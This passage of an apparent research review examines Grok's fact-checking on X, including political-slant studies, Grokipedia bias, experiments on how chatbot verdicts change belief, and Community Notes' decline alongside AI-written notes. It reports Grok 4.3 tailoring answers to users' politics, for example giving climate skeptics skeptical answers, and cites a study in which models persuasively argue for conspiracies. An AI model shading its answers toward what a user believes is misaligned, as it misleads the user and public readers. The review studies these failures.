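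Accounts of the test differ on whether the model stayed the same. The Decoder says reporters applied old prompts through the API, while Brookings describes a comparison of the versions released in May and July. xAI introduced Grok 4 between those releases, so if the reporters also switched models, some of the change in answers could be due to training.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of prompts would miss much of what happens on X. It can't detect a slant from training, because that slant is present under every prompt, and it can't include instructions that xAI never published. If the reporters took their July prompts from GitHub, their reconstruction lacked a line that xAI itself considered harmful. The test also used survey questions, mostly about opinions. A prompt that changes the answer to "Should the government do more?" may have much less effect on whether the bot says a photograph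 is genuine.

Later in 2025, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in new chats. On the Political Compass Test, Grok had moved noticeably to the right since an earlier study, while the other mainstream chatbots had not changed much. But on a Pew Research Center quiz, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal". Brookings attributes the rightward shift mostly to fine-tuning, a form of extra training. An overnight change in answers seems more likely to come from a new prompt, though the quiz results cannot settle this. The results do show that Grok's apparent politics depend heavily on the questions asked.

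### Verdicts on Republicans and Democrats

*@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok was more likely to rate posts on X inaccurate when they came from accounts that lean Republican, as was Perplexity's bot. The data include the months when Musk's company, xAI, was changing Grok's instructions, so the finding is evidence against the idea that xAI had made Grok favor Republicans.

This agrees with earlier research using professional fact-checkers and with a study of Community Notes, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025). The study relied on notes that needed support from raters who usually disagree, so it is less open to the objection that fact-checkers lean left. If all these judges find more errors in Republicans' posts, the simplest explanation is that the Republican posts people questioned contained more errors.

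The difference between the parties cannot show by itself that Grok is fair, though. The share of a party's posts that a chatbot rates inaccurate depends on how many of them are actually inaccurate, and on two kinds of performance:

share rated inaccurate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of posts that are inaccurate, c is the share of inaccurate posts that the bot rates inaccurate, and f is the share of accurate posts that it rates inaccurate. Suppose the bot treats both parties alike, with c = 0.8 and f = 0.2. If 40% of the first party's posts and 30% of the second's are inaccurate, the bot will rate 44% of the first party's posts and 38% of the second's inaccurate. A biased bot with the same c could produce the same two figures even if 35% of each party's posts were inaccurate, with f at about 0.25 for the first party and 0.15 for the second.

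A bot with a mild bias in favor of Republicans could still rate more of their posts inaccurate than Democrats' posts, if Republicans made enough false claims. To measure bias, researchers would have to test the bot on posts whose accuracy they already know and compare its mistakes by party. The existing results make it unlikely that Grok strongly favored Republicans in 2025, but they don't rule out a smaller bias.

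According to The Decoder, xAI says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". If neutrality means applying the same standard to every post, Grok can rule against one side more often and still be neutral. If it means that both sides should come out equally well, xAI would have to make Grok less accurate whenever one side makes more false claims.

Climate change is a case where the two meanings conflict. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that Grok had started using arguments from climate deniers that earlier versions had not used. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that when a journalist asked about the shift, Grok responded that steps to make it "politically neutral" could amplify minority views. A chatbot's account of why it changed isn't evidence of what its developers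 did, but the mechanism is plausible, because an instruction to represent all parties gives more room to a view that few experts hold.

The philosopher Dan Williams takes the verdicts on Republicans as a sign that Musk's control is limited. According to Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti woke AI*, Williams argues that Grok keeps converging on the same expert-backed information as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, despite efforts to steer it elsewhere. One likely reason is that the models learn from and search overlapping sources. An owner who wants accurate answers on most topics can't easily make the model distrust those sources only on politics.

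### Answers that embarrass Musk

Grok also contradicts its owner, sometimes in threads he has joined. On the night of 8 November 2026, Musk tagged it to ask about a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade. Grok called the meme "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted posts by the account, including one that said the label Nazi "feels like a compliment". It later added that Musk had responded to the account and reposted it several times before. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reported both answers.

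The second answer shows that no filter reliably protects Musk from criticism. It is weaker evidence about slant in general, because the bot only had to find evidence in the account's own posts. The first answer is more worrying because it concerned a historical claim that depends on context and choice of comparison, and Grok largely endorsed a meme that Landymore describes as spreading racist myths. A user who had seen only one of these replies could have concluded either that Grok was critical of Musk or that it repeated his views.

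### What newer tests find

By 2026, researchers were looking for slant in what xAI's models write as well as in how they answer quizzes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the alternative encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. The text's lean was the difference between the two.

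In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For example, Wikipedia reported neutrally that Ohio's governor had signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence about the signing called him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Among Democrats, 53% of biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia, and their average lean hardly differed between the two sites.

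The researchers then compared the texts with each politician's voting record in Congress, scored from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply with that score as Wikipedia's did. The difference between the sites followed a simple line:

shift to the right ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart rather than favoring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician in the voice of their supporters. But by this formula, a politician with a score of 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, while one with a score of −0.5 moves only about 0.05 to the left. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia therefore has a rightward tilt as well as a wider spread. The comparison doesn't establish which site is closer to neutral, and the program can't reliably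 distinguish taking a side from describing someone's positions.

The study also tested whether the biographies favored Republicans backed by Musk's political committee, America PAC, which had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of them. Those 27 biographies leaned 0.172 further right than their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the committee's money. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so the rightward lean doesn't seem to depend on Musk's backing. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it rules out a large one.

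Timoneda tested whether the answer depends on who is asking, which matters more in a thread. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, the user first revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies. The scripts were otherwise the same, so differences in the replies could be traced to the user's apparent politics.

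On climate change, a score of 10 meant full agreement with the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 when the user was a strong skeptic. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to skeptics took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the danger exaggerated. Four of the other systems scored nearly the same whoever asked. Grok's answers moved back toward the consensus when the user pressed for a direct reply, but someone who tags it once in a thread may never press it.

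Flattery explains part of this. Grok also adapted more than any other system to whether the user liked pineapple on pizza, a topic on which xAI presumably has no position. But flattery can't explain why even users who strongly accepted the climate evidence received an average of only 8.35, below the score for users with no stated views, or why Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals on abortion.

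An older version, Grok 3, had accommodated both liberals and conservatives. Timoneda ran the abortion script on it in February 2026, using a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3, tested in July, gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. It averaged 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones. Its answers to moderate conservatives were less extreme than Grok 3's, and the main change was that it no longer agreed with liberals.

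A simple average would have hidden this difference because both versions usually declined to take a side. If each refusal counts as a neutral 5, their averages are 5.10 and 4.72. The prompts on GitHub did not change between the two tests, so they can't explain the difference. New training is a likely explanation, but Timoneda stresses that the data do not show whether xAI intended the result. The earlier model is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison without the saved conversations.

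These were private conversations, and most posts that tag the bot on X reveal much less about the user. But the bot can have other clues, such as the user's earlier posts in the thread or the text of their profile, which Grok has repeated in past replies. If it adapts to these clues as Grok 4.3 did in the test, a climate skeptic who tags it may get a more skeptical answer than an opponent would, and everyone else in the thread will see that answer without knowing that the user's politics affected it.

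## Survey experiments on what readers believe after a chatbot's verdict

Public threads show what a chatbot answered but not whether anyone believed it. Wack and Warren, for example, could count Grok's verdicts but not observe whether the people who asked for them changed their minds. Survey experiments provide some of the missing evidence by measuring what people believe with and without an AI fact-check.

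*@Grok Is This True?* reports the experiment closest to conditions on X. In the February 2026 version, Renault and colleagues describe a preregistered test of fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on 1,592 Americans. They measured belief accuracy, or how closely people's beliefs matched the facts. Rand, a co-author, summarized the result as a meaningful shift in the direction of the fact-check. The paper describes the effect as comparable in size to those found in studies of professional fact-checking.

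Glauser describes one such study, which Cameron Martel led in 2023 with over 14,000 participants. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 people in 100 believed a false headline without a label, about 29 would still believe it with one. An AI verdict with a similar effect would change some minds, but most people who believed the claim would still believe it.

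A shift in readers' beliefs toward a chatbot's verdict is an improvement only if the verdict is right. Comparing effects across studies is risky because the claims and questions differ. In an earlier experiment, a chatbot did much worse than human fact-checkers on the same headlines.

### ChatGPT and human fact-checkers on the same headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024, first released in 2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search and is now long out of date. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-check, some saw one by humans, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to see ChatGPT's.

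The researchers measured discernment, which is high when people believe true headlines and reject false ones:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points (95% confidence interval: −10.0 to +0.9), so overall they did not help, though they did not clearly do harm.

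ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as an error. ChatGPT's answers did harm in particular cases: belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points.

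Those six headlines account for most of the estimated loss. The four were a fifth of the true headlines, and the two were a tenth of the false ones, so their contribution was:

0.2 × 12.8 + 0.1 × 9.1 ≈ 3.5 points out of 4.5

ChatGPT's unsure answers may have raised belief because of their wording. They often began "It is possible that", which a hurried reader could take as mild support. With only two such headlines, though, the effect could also be due to something peculiar to them.

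ChatGPT's worse performance than the humans is better explained by its poor record on true headlines than by a general distrust of AI, even though participants knew that it had written the fact-checks. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had been involved.

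### Newer chatbots help when they are right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used more capable chatbots, which ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and each was prompted to reflect the politics of its outlets. Both had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

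Each participant first rated eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust. They then put at least one question about each headline to a chatbot and rated it again. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, for four headlines each, while the 293 in the second picked one and used it throughout. The average changes in trust were as follows:

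| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Wrong verdicts misled people somewhat less about false headlines. An "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in them. The explicit label may explain the difference, since readers are less likely to mistake it for support than a phrase like "It is possible that".

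The results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If it is right about a share *a* of both true and false headlines and always gives a definite verdict, the first study's figures imply:

gain in discernment = *a* × (0.93 + 0.78) − (1 − *a*) × (0.96 + 0.45)

Discernment here is trust in true headlines minus trust in false ones. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise discernment by 1.40 points, and one that is right 75% of the time would raise it by 0.93. A chatbot that is right less than about 45% of the time would make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These estimates assume that people react to headlines the chatbot gets wrong as they would to any others, but those headlines may be unusual.

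In the experiments, the chatbots correctly labeled between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and whether the headline was true. In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed 15% of true headlines. He and colleagues suspect that web search and the fact-checking setup explain much of the contrast with that experiment, along with more recent headlines and a live conversation instead of screenshots.

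Unlike the earlier design, theirs had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it, which could inflate the measured effects of both right and wrong verdicts.

A positive average effect also does little for the person who is the subject of a wrong verdict. Grok misidentified a genuine photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza as one of a Yemeni child in 2018. In these studies, this kind of error lowered trust in true headlines by about one point.

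A chatbot does not seem to be much less persuasive when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, which suggests that the operator's instructions can protect readers better than their own skepticism does.

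### The effect of Grok's name

When participants in the Renault experiment knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Responses to Perplexity's fact-checks did not divide along party lines. On X, users can always see the name of the account. Rand says that trust in Grok is also highly polarized, and he sees the results as a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". Republicans are presumably more receptive to Grok's fact-checks, since they are also more likely than Democrats to ask for one.

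The split appeared when people learned the source, so it probably comes from what they already thought of Grok or its owner rather than from the wording of the answers. Perplexity has no owner who argues about politics on X. It is also less famous, so many participants may have had no opinion of it.

The results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. Most participants correctly perceived which way each chatbot leaned, but the lean had little influence on how much participants changed their views. The chatbots were unfamiliar and had no celebrity behind them. Participants saw examples of the news outlets each chatbot used, but no label calling the chatbot liberal or conservative.

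The chatbot's politics did matter somewhat for true headlines that favored the other side. On seven-point scales of political leaning, the first study's model implies that each step of distance between reader and chatbot changed the gain in trust by:

0.099 − 0.051 × distance between reader and headline

For a true headline two steps from the reader's own views, the political distance between reader and chatbot has almost no effect. For one four steps away, each step of distance from the chatbot reduces the gain by about 0.1 points, so a chatbot four steps away would produce a gain about 0.4 points smaller than one that shared the reader's politics. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. A conservative could therefore be as willing to stop believing a false story when a left-leaning chatbot rejects it as when a right-leaning one does, but less willing to accept the left-leaning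 chatbot's verdict that a story favoring Democrats is true.

When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, much as Democrats and Republicans on X divide between Perplexity and Grok. Accurate verdicts still moved trust in the correct direction. The two sides can therefore end up believing the same facts even if they use different chatbots, provided that both chatbots are usually accurate. The experiment made accuracy likely by steering both chatbots to the same fact-checking sites.

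Republicans' trust in Grok could be useful because Grok often rates posts by Republicans as inaccurate. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) argues that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional methods to stop Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. But people who trust Grok more are also more likely to be misled by its mistakes, and those who dismiss it because of Musk don't benefit when it is right.

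### What people expect Grok to answer

A verdict of "true" does little to persuade someone who thinks the chatbot confirms everything. To find out what people expect, Wack and Warren included a question in a survey of 1,000 American adults between 25 and 30 September 2026. After a short introduction to Grok, respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate the fraction of all fact-check questions to which Grok responds that the claim was true. The median answer, after weighting to match the population, was 45–54%.

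Wack and Warren compare this with their finding that 51.4% of Grok's clear verdicts were "true", and conclude that the public's expectations match Grok's behavior. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 45–54% was the middle of the seven options, which people with no idea might well choose. The median can also fall in that range if half the public thinks Grok confirms nearly everything and the other half thinks it rejects nearly everything.

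The 51.4% figure also leaves out mixed verdicts and refusals, although the survey question covered everything Grok is asked to judge. With those included, Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true. Popular posts get many calls, and counting each answered call separately lowers the share to about 36%. If the question is read literally, then, the typical respondent guessed one range too high. Still, the results make it unlikely that most Americans think Grok only debunks claims. The survey didn't measure how often they think Grok is right, which probably has more influence on whether they believe it.

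### From paid participants to people in a thread

Participants in these experiments had to look at the fact-check, or at least had it in front of them. He and colleagues required participants to use the chatbot before submitting a second rating. On X, half of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer, while the posts that start the threads usually get tens of thousands. If ten of a reply's 20 viewers believed a false claim and the reply worked as well as a professional label, about three of the ten would change their minds. The thousands who saw only the post would be unaffected.

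Those few viewers are also not a random sample of the public. The DeVerna experiment gives some idea of how much this can matter. In one part of it, people could press a button to see ChatGPT's fact-check of a headline. They opened an average of about 22 of the 40 fact-checks, but roughly half of them opened nearly all and the rest only a handful. Where ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who had opened the fact-check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who had not.

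Reading "false" is unlikely to have persuaded them that a headline was true. More likely, people who use such a button are more trusting to begin with, or they check the headlines they already find plausible. DeVerna and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot establish cause, because people chose for themselves whether to use the button. Similarly, if people who call Grok on X turn out to hold more false beliefs than others, that would not show that Grok misled them.

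Most of Grok's viewers are probably already following a dispute, and some are taking part in it. A survey participant loses nothing by changing a rating, but someone who has just defended a claim in public has to back down in front of an audience to accept a correction. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, come closest to testing how the person being corrected responds. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and had an AI respond to the specific claim each had described.

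The conversations reduced people's confidence in their claims more than either an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Confidence fell most among those who had denied the election result most strongly. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its reply to the person's information or to their values. People can evidently accept correction from a chatbot even on a subject central to their politics.

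But these exchanges were private, and the AI could answer each person's reasons at length. Grok's short replies in public threads are more like the simple statement, which worked less well.

Survey participants also normally see one verdict per claim, whereas readers of a popular post on X may see several conflicting ones. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation, but their participants stayed to receive the correction, which readers on X may not do.

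## Comparisons with Community Notes and the effect on other corrections

Someone who doubts a post on X can tag a chatbot such as Grok, write a Community Note, ask volunteers for one, reply with a link, or scroll on. Grok adds to the corrections available if the people who tag it would otherwise have scrolled on, but if they would have written a note, it replaces one that X might have shown to everyone who saw the post. Researchers can't observe what people would have done without Grok, so they have used indirect evidence, such as the number of notes before and after its launch and the notes that appeared on posts people asked about.

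### Fewer notes after Grok's launch

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou looked at the overall numbers in a working paper, *From Notes to Bots* (2026). Indicator reports that they took the three months before Grok's introduction and projected how participation in Community Notes would have continued without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly lower than projected. The estimated effect is a simple difference:

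effect = actual participation − participation projected from the earlier trend

Suppose the trend pointed to 90,000 notes in May 2025. The actual number was about 60,000, half of January's 120,000, according to NBC News figures cited by Gizmodo. The method would attribute the 30,000-note shortfall to Grok, even if something else caused it. Three months is also too short a period to reveal a seasonal pattern, and a new American president took office during these three, when political posts may have attracted more notes than usual.

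At least one other change affected the months after the launch. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) report in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that notes briefly disappeared from X in May 2025 and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. A week-long drop of that size would lower a three-month average by only about 3%, so the outage can't explain a large decline, but a before-and-after comparison would still count the drop as part of Grok's effect.

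Community Notes was also weakening before anyone could tag Grok. Indicator found that the share of notes X displayed fell from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025. Volunteers were also leaving sooner. Of those who started writing notes in the first half of 2023, 46% were still active a year later, compared with 40% of those who started in the second half. Both figures predate Grok's arrival in threads. But the number of people writing notes each month held fairly steady through 2024 and fell mostly in 2025, so the earlier problems don't fully explain the drop that Zhou and Hou measured.

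Renault and colleagues also found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok's introduction. They suggested that language models may be "more of a substitute, rather than complement" for Community Notes, but said their data did not establish a causal effect.

Wack and Warren's yearly totals offer another hint that some people switched from writing Community Notes to asking Grok. Between 2024 and 2025, notes calling a post misleading fell by 17%, while notes defending a post as "not misleading" fell by 40%, from 250,197 to 151,298. X never displays defending notes, but Grok can confirm a post in public, so people who wanted to defend one had the most to gain by switching. There are other possible explanations. 2024 was an American election year, and AI writers added to the critical notes from September 2025. Contributors also often write a defending note to oppose someone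 else's proposed correction, so fewer corrections would mean fewer defenses.

Grok may also change how users correct each other directly. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, presents asking Grok as an alternative to confronting a poster, which often provokes insults and discourages people from correcting anyone. Asking Grok lets people who would have stayed silent raise a doubt with less risk. But some users may type "@grok is this true?" when they would otherwise have posted a link to the evidence, and Grok's answer often contains no link.

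### Notes on the posts people asked about

Bobek and colleagues matched 69,157 queried posts from spring 2025 to X's public Community Notes records. Users had requested a note on 11.2% of the posts, and volunteers had written at least one on 4.9%. Of the 8,018 notes on these posts, 18.8% earned "Helpful" status.

Wack and Warren found more overlap in early 2026 than Bobek and colleagues had. Of the 29,294 queried posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 15.6% had at least one note and 3.3% had a displayed note. One reason for the higher figures is that Wack and Warren collected only requests for a check, while Bobek and colleagues included every kind of call to Grok. In the Bobek data, 10% of the posts that someone had asked Grok to verify had a note. Wack and Warren also excluded replies, which rarely get notes, and by 2026 AI programs were writing notes too.

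Both studies suggest that Grok usually answers on posts with no displayed Community Note. Wack and Warren count about thirty Grok answers for every queried post with a displayed note. The true ratio is probably higher, because they sampled a tenth of the calls to Grok but had all the notes on the posts in their sample.

Volunteers concentrate on posts that many people see. Among the fifth of queried posts with the most likes, 34.4% had a note, compared with 1.2% of the fifth with the fewest. Getting a note displayed is harder than getting one written. Posts with any note had received 33.6% of all the likes in the sample, but those with a displayed note had only 5.3%. Some displayed notes may have reduced the likes a post later received, which would make the 5.3% figure look too low.

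Grok is much faster than Community Notes. It answered in a median of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first sampled call to Grok. Only 5.7% of displayed notes were up before that call, though 82.7% were up within a day of it. The sample includes only a tenth of the calls, so the real first call often came earlier and the true gap is probably longer.

Much of the delay seems to come after someone has written a note. On posts that received any note, the first one appeared a median of half an hour after the first sampled call to the chatbot, and 45.5% of first notes appeared before that call. Volunteers and people who call the chatbot tend to react to a post at about the same time. A note then needs ratings from people who usually disagree, and most notes never get enough.

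Bobek and colleagues also tested whether posts with more calls to Grok went on to get more notes. They used a regression to hold other features of the posts constant, such as topic, likes, replies and the author's followers. The number of calls made no significant difference to whether users requested a note or whether X displayed one. The researchers conclude from this that the two systems run largely in parallel and complement each other.

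That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Calls to Grok are mostly replies, so holding the number of replies constant may remove some of the effect the researchers were testing for. Their random sample also caught only some of the calls on each post, and an imprecise count makes any real relationship look weaker. Most importantly, every post in the comparison had at least one call. If Grok had led thousands of volunteers to stop writing notes, all of these posts would have received fewer, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the loss. The finding is therefore compatible with the general decline that Zhou and Hou report. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether Grok influences the number or timing of notes.

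### Accurate posts get no confirmation

Wack and Warren's main finding concerns accurate posts that people doubt. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Community Notes can't show readers that any of these posts are true, because it doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Wack and Warren found this restriction in the program's published code. Both rules that can get a note displayed apply only to notes that call the post misleading, while the rules that reject notes also apply to notes that confirm it.

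Volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of the queried posts. These made up 27.3% of all notes on those posts, but X displayed none of them.

Someone who doubts an accurate post therefore gets little help from Community Notes. A post may have no displayed note because volunteers found nothing wrong, because nobody looked, or because a critical note is still waiting for ratings. Of the posts Grok judged true, 89.6% had no note of any kind. When readers doubted the genuine photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza, volunteers could have attached a note to posts that called it fake, but no note could have appeared under the photograph itself to say it was real.

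Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm that a claim is true. Wack and Warren analyzed 115,952 verdicts from 39 organizations and found that 8% were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, an American news outlet that answers questions from its readers, with 73.7%. Fact-checkers who choose their own claims look for false ones, while readers, like people who ask Grok, also ask about claims that turn out to be true.

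This kind of doubt matters because people are worse at recognizing true news than false news, according to a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles that Wack and Warren cite. They also cite experiments that found efforts against misinformation can make people more skeptical of accurate reports. A system that only flags errors could add to that skepticism.

The 51.4% figure rests on Grok's own verdicts, so it would be wrong if Grok confirmed too much or too little. Wack and Warren tested this with the second model, from Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok judged 46.9% of posts true when each call counted separately. If Perplexity's model was right wherever the two differed, the corrected share is:

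0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.50

The share barely moves because the mistakes in each direction nearly cancel out. The calculation can't correct for errors that both models make. Missing posts also add uncertainty, since 11.5% of the queried posts were deleted or private by August 2026, and people may be more likely to delete false posts. Even if every missing post had been false, the share of true posts would still be about 45%. A large part of what people question is therefore accurate, but the split may not be exactly even.

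Wack and Warren suggest that platforms try displaying confirming notes that meet the same standard of agreement as critical ones. In their data, where Grok gave a clear verdict, volunteers wrote 1,046 confirming notes on posts it judged true and 1,037 on posts it judged false. Raters marked the notes on "false" posts as "Helpful" slightly more often, 62.2% of the time compared with 58.6% for notes on "true" posts. Grok was surely wrong about some of these posts, but many of the notes probably came from people defending their own side. If X displayed confirming notes based on simple approval instead of that standard of agreement, it could endorse many false posts.

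Grok and Community Notes sometimes conflict. X displayed a critical note on 1.6% of the posts Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. Among posts with a displayed note and a clear Grok verdict, Grok had called about 19% true. The notes on these posts did not always contradict Grok's verdict. Wack and Warren had Claude read the 171 notes, and it classified 57.3% as denying the post's central claim and 37.4% as objecting to its framing, missing context, outdated information or a detail. One note said that "the core story is true", but X displayed it under the same label it puts on corrections of outright falsehoods.

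### AI programs now write about half of the displayed notes

X admitted AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. Indicator reported that they wrote about 11% of displayed notes that December and 18% in early January, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

The largest of these writers is the Community Writer, a program that belongs to X's parent company and is described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, and in June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. The researchers work for the company and built the program, so they have an interest in its success, but X publishes the underlying data on notes and ratings.

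The number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers started, comparing late summer 2025 with September 2026. If the Community Writer's share of displayed notes was the same in September as in June, AI notes account for the whole increase. For every 100 notes displayed before the change, 186 were displayed in September, and the Community Writer would have written about 97 of them. Everyone else, including other AI programs, would have written the other 89, so people would have had at least 11% fewer notes on display than a year earlier, when human participation had already declined.

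It is unclear whether AI notes caused that fall. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. Some of those people might have written a good note if the program had been slower. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the program's note came first 60% of the time. Readers still get a correction when the program writes the note, but volunteers get less practice and credit.

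Volunteers whose notes are never displayed might also give up. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below it, since chance largely decides which side such a note falls on. They estimated that display raised the probability of writing another note by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so display may make no difference.

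AI writers have also linked calls directly to notes. X now treats a call such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and one call can be enough to put the post on a list that qualified AI writers receive. The spring 2025 data from Bobek and colleagues predate this link, so their finding that calls do not predict notes may no longer hold. Still, few posts on the list get a note. Of the about 683,000 posts on it over four weeks in June 2026, roughly 3,600 (0.5%) got a displayed note from the Community Writer.

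Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) cite invented facts and a lack of specialist knowledge as weaknesses of AI-written notes. Indicator adds that the languages and topics covered now depend on how a few operators set up their programs. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product and one of the researchers behind the Community Writer paper, responded that the growing number of AI notes displayed shows that people value them. People still rate every note before X displays it.

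### What agreement provides

If people relied on Grok instead of writing and rating notes, the main loss would be the requirement that people who usually disagree agree on a correction. That requirement keeps the larger political camp from deciding alone, and it can also stop mistakes. That's Nonsense reported that Grok cited the unapproved note about MSNBC's protest footage, spreading an error that the rating process had kept off the post.

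A Community Note is displayed only after people with different outlooks have supported it, which also gives readers on both sides a reason to accept it. By contrast, *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Republicans and Democrats respond differently to a fact-check when they know that it comes from Grok. Everyone who sees a post also sees its note, and Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply from Grok got only 44 views, so Grok can hardly slow a popular post in the same way.

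Outsiders can also check how a note came to be displayed. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring program, which allowed Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues to recalculate the scores. Outsiders cannot check a verdict from Grok this way, because the model's training is private and the published instructions may be out of date.

Most notes never reach a decision because raters must agree. Among notes written since January 2024, 87.1% were still waiting for enough ratings from a varied enough group. Holding other features constant, Bobek and colleagues found that the odds of a displayed note were about 37% lower for posts about society and 29% lower for posts about politics. A rule that requires opponents to agree may often produce nothing on such divisive subjects. In early 2026, 96.7% of the posts users asked Grok about had no displayed note, so Grok's answers on them did not override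 any public agreement. Any loss of agreed corrections would fall mainly on widely seen posts, where volunteers are most active and a correction reaches the most people.

Grok and Community Notes are less independent than they look because Grok has a growing role in writing the notes. When Grok cites a Community Note to support a verdict, another version of Grok may have drafted that note. Similarly, a volunteer who asks Grok whether a proposed note is accurate may be checking it with much the same model that wrote it. Human ratings are a safeguard only if enough raters check the evidence themselves.

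## Tests of design choices for answers given in public

Grok usually answers within a minute, and nobody checks the reply first. A Community Note appears only after hours of rating, if it appears at all. An operator could borrow from both systems, and could also change what the chatbot reads, when it withholds a verdict and who can inspect it. The evidence for these choices is uneven:

| Design choice | Evidence so far |
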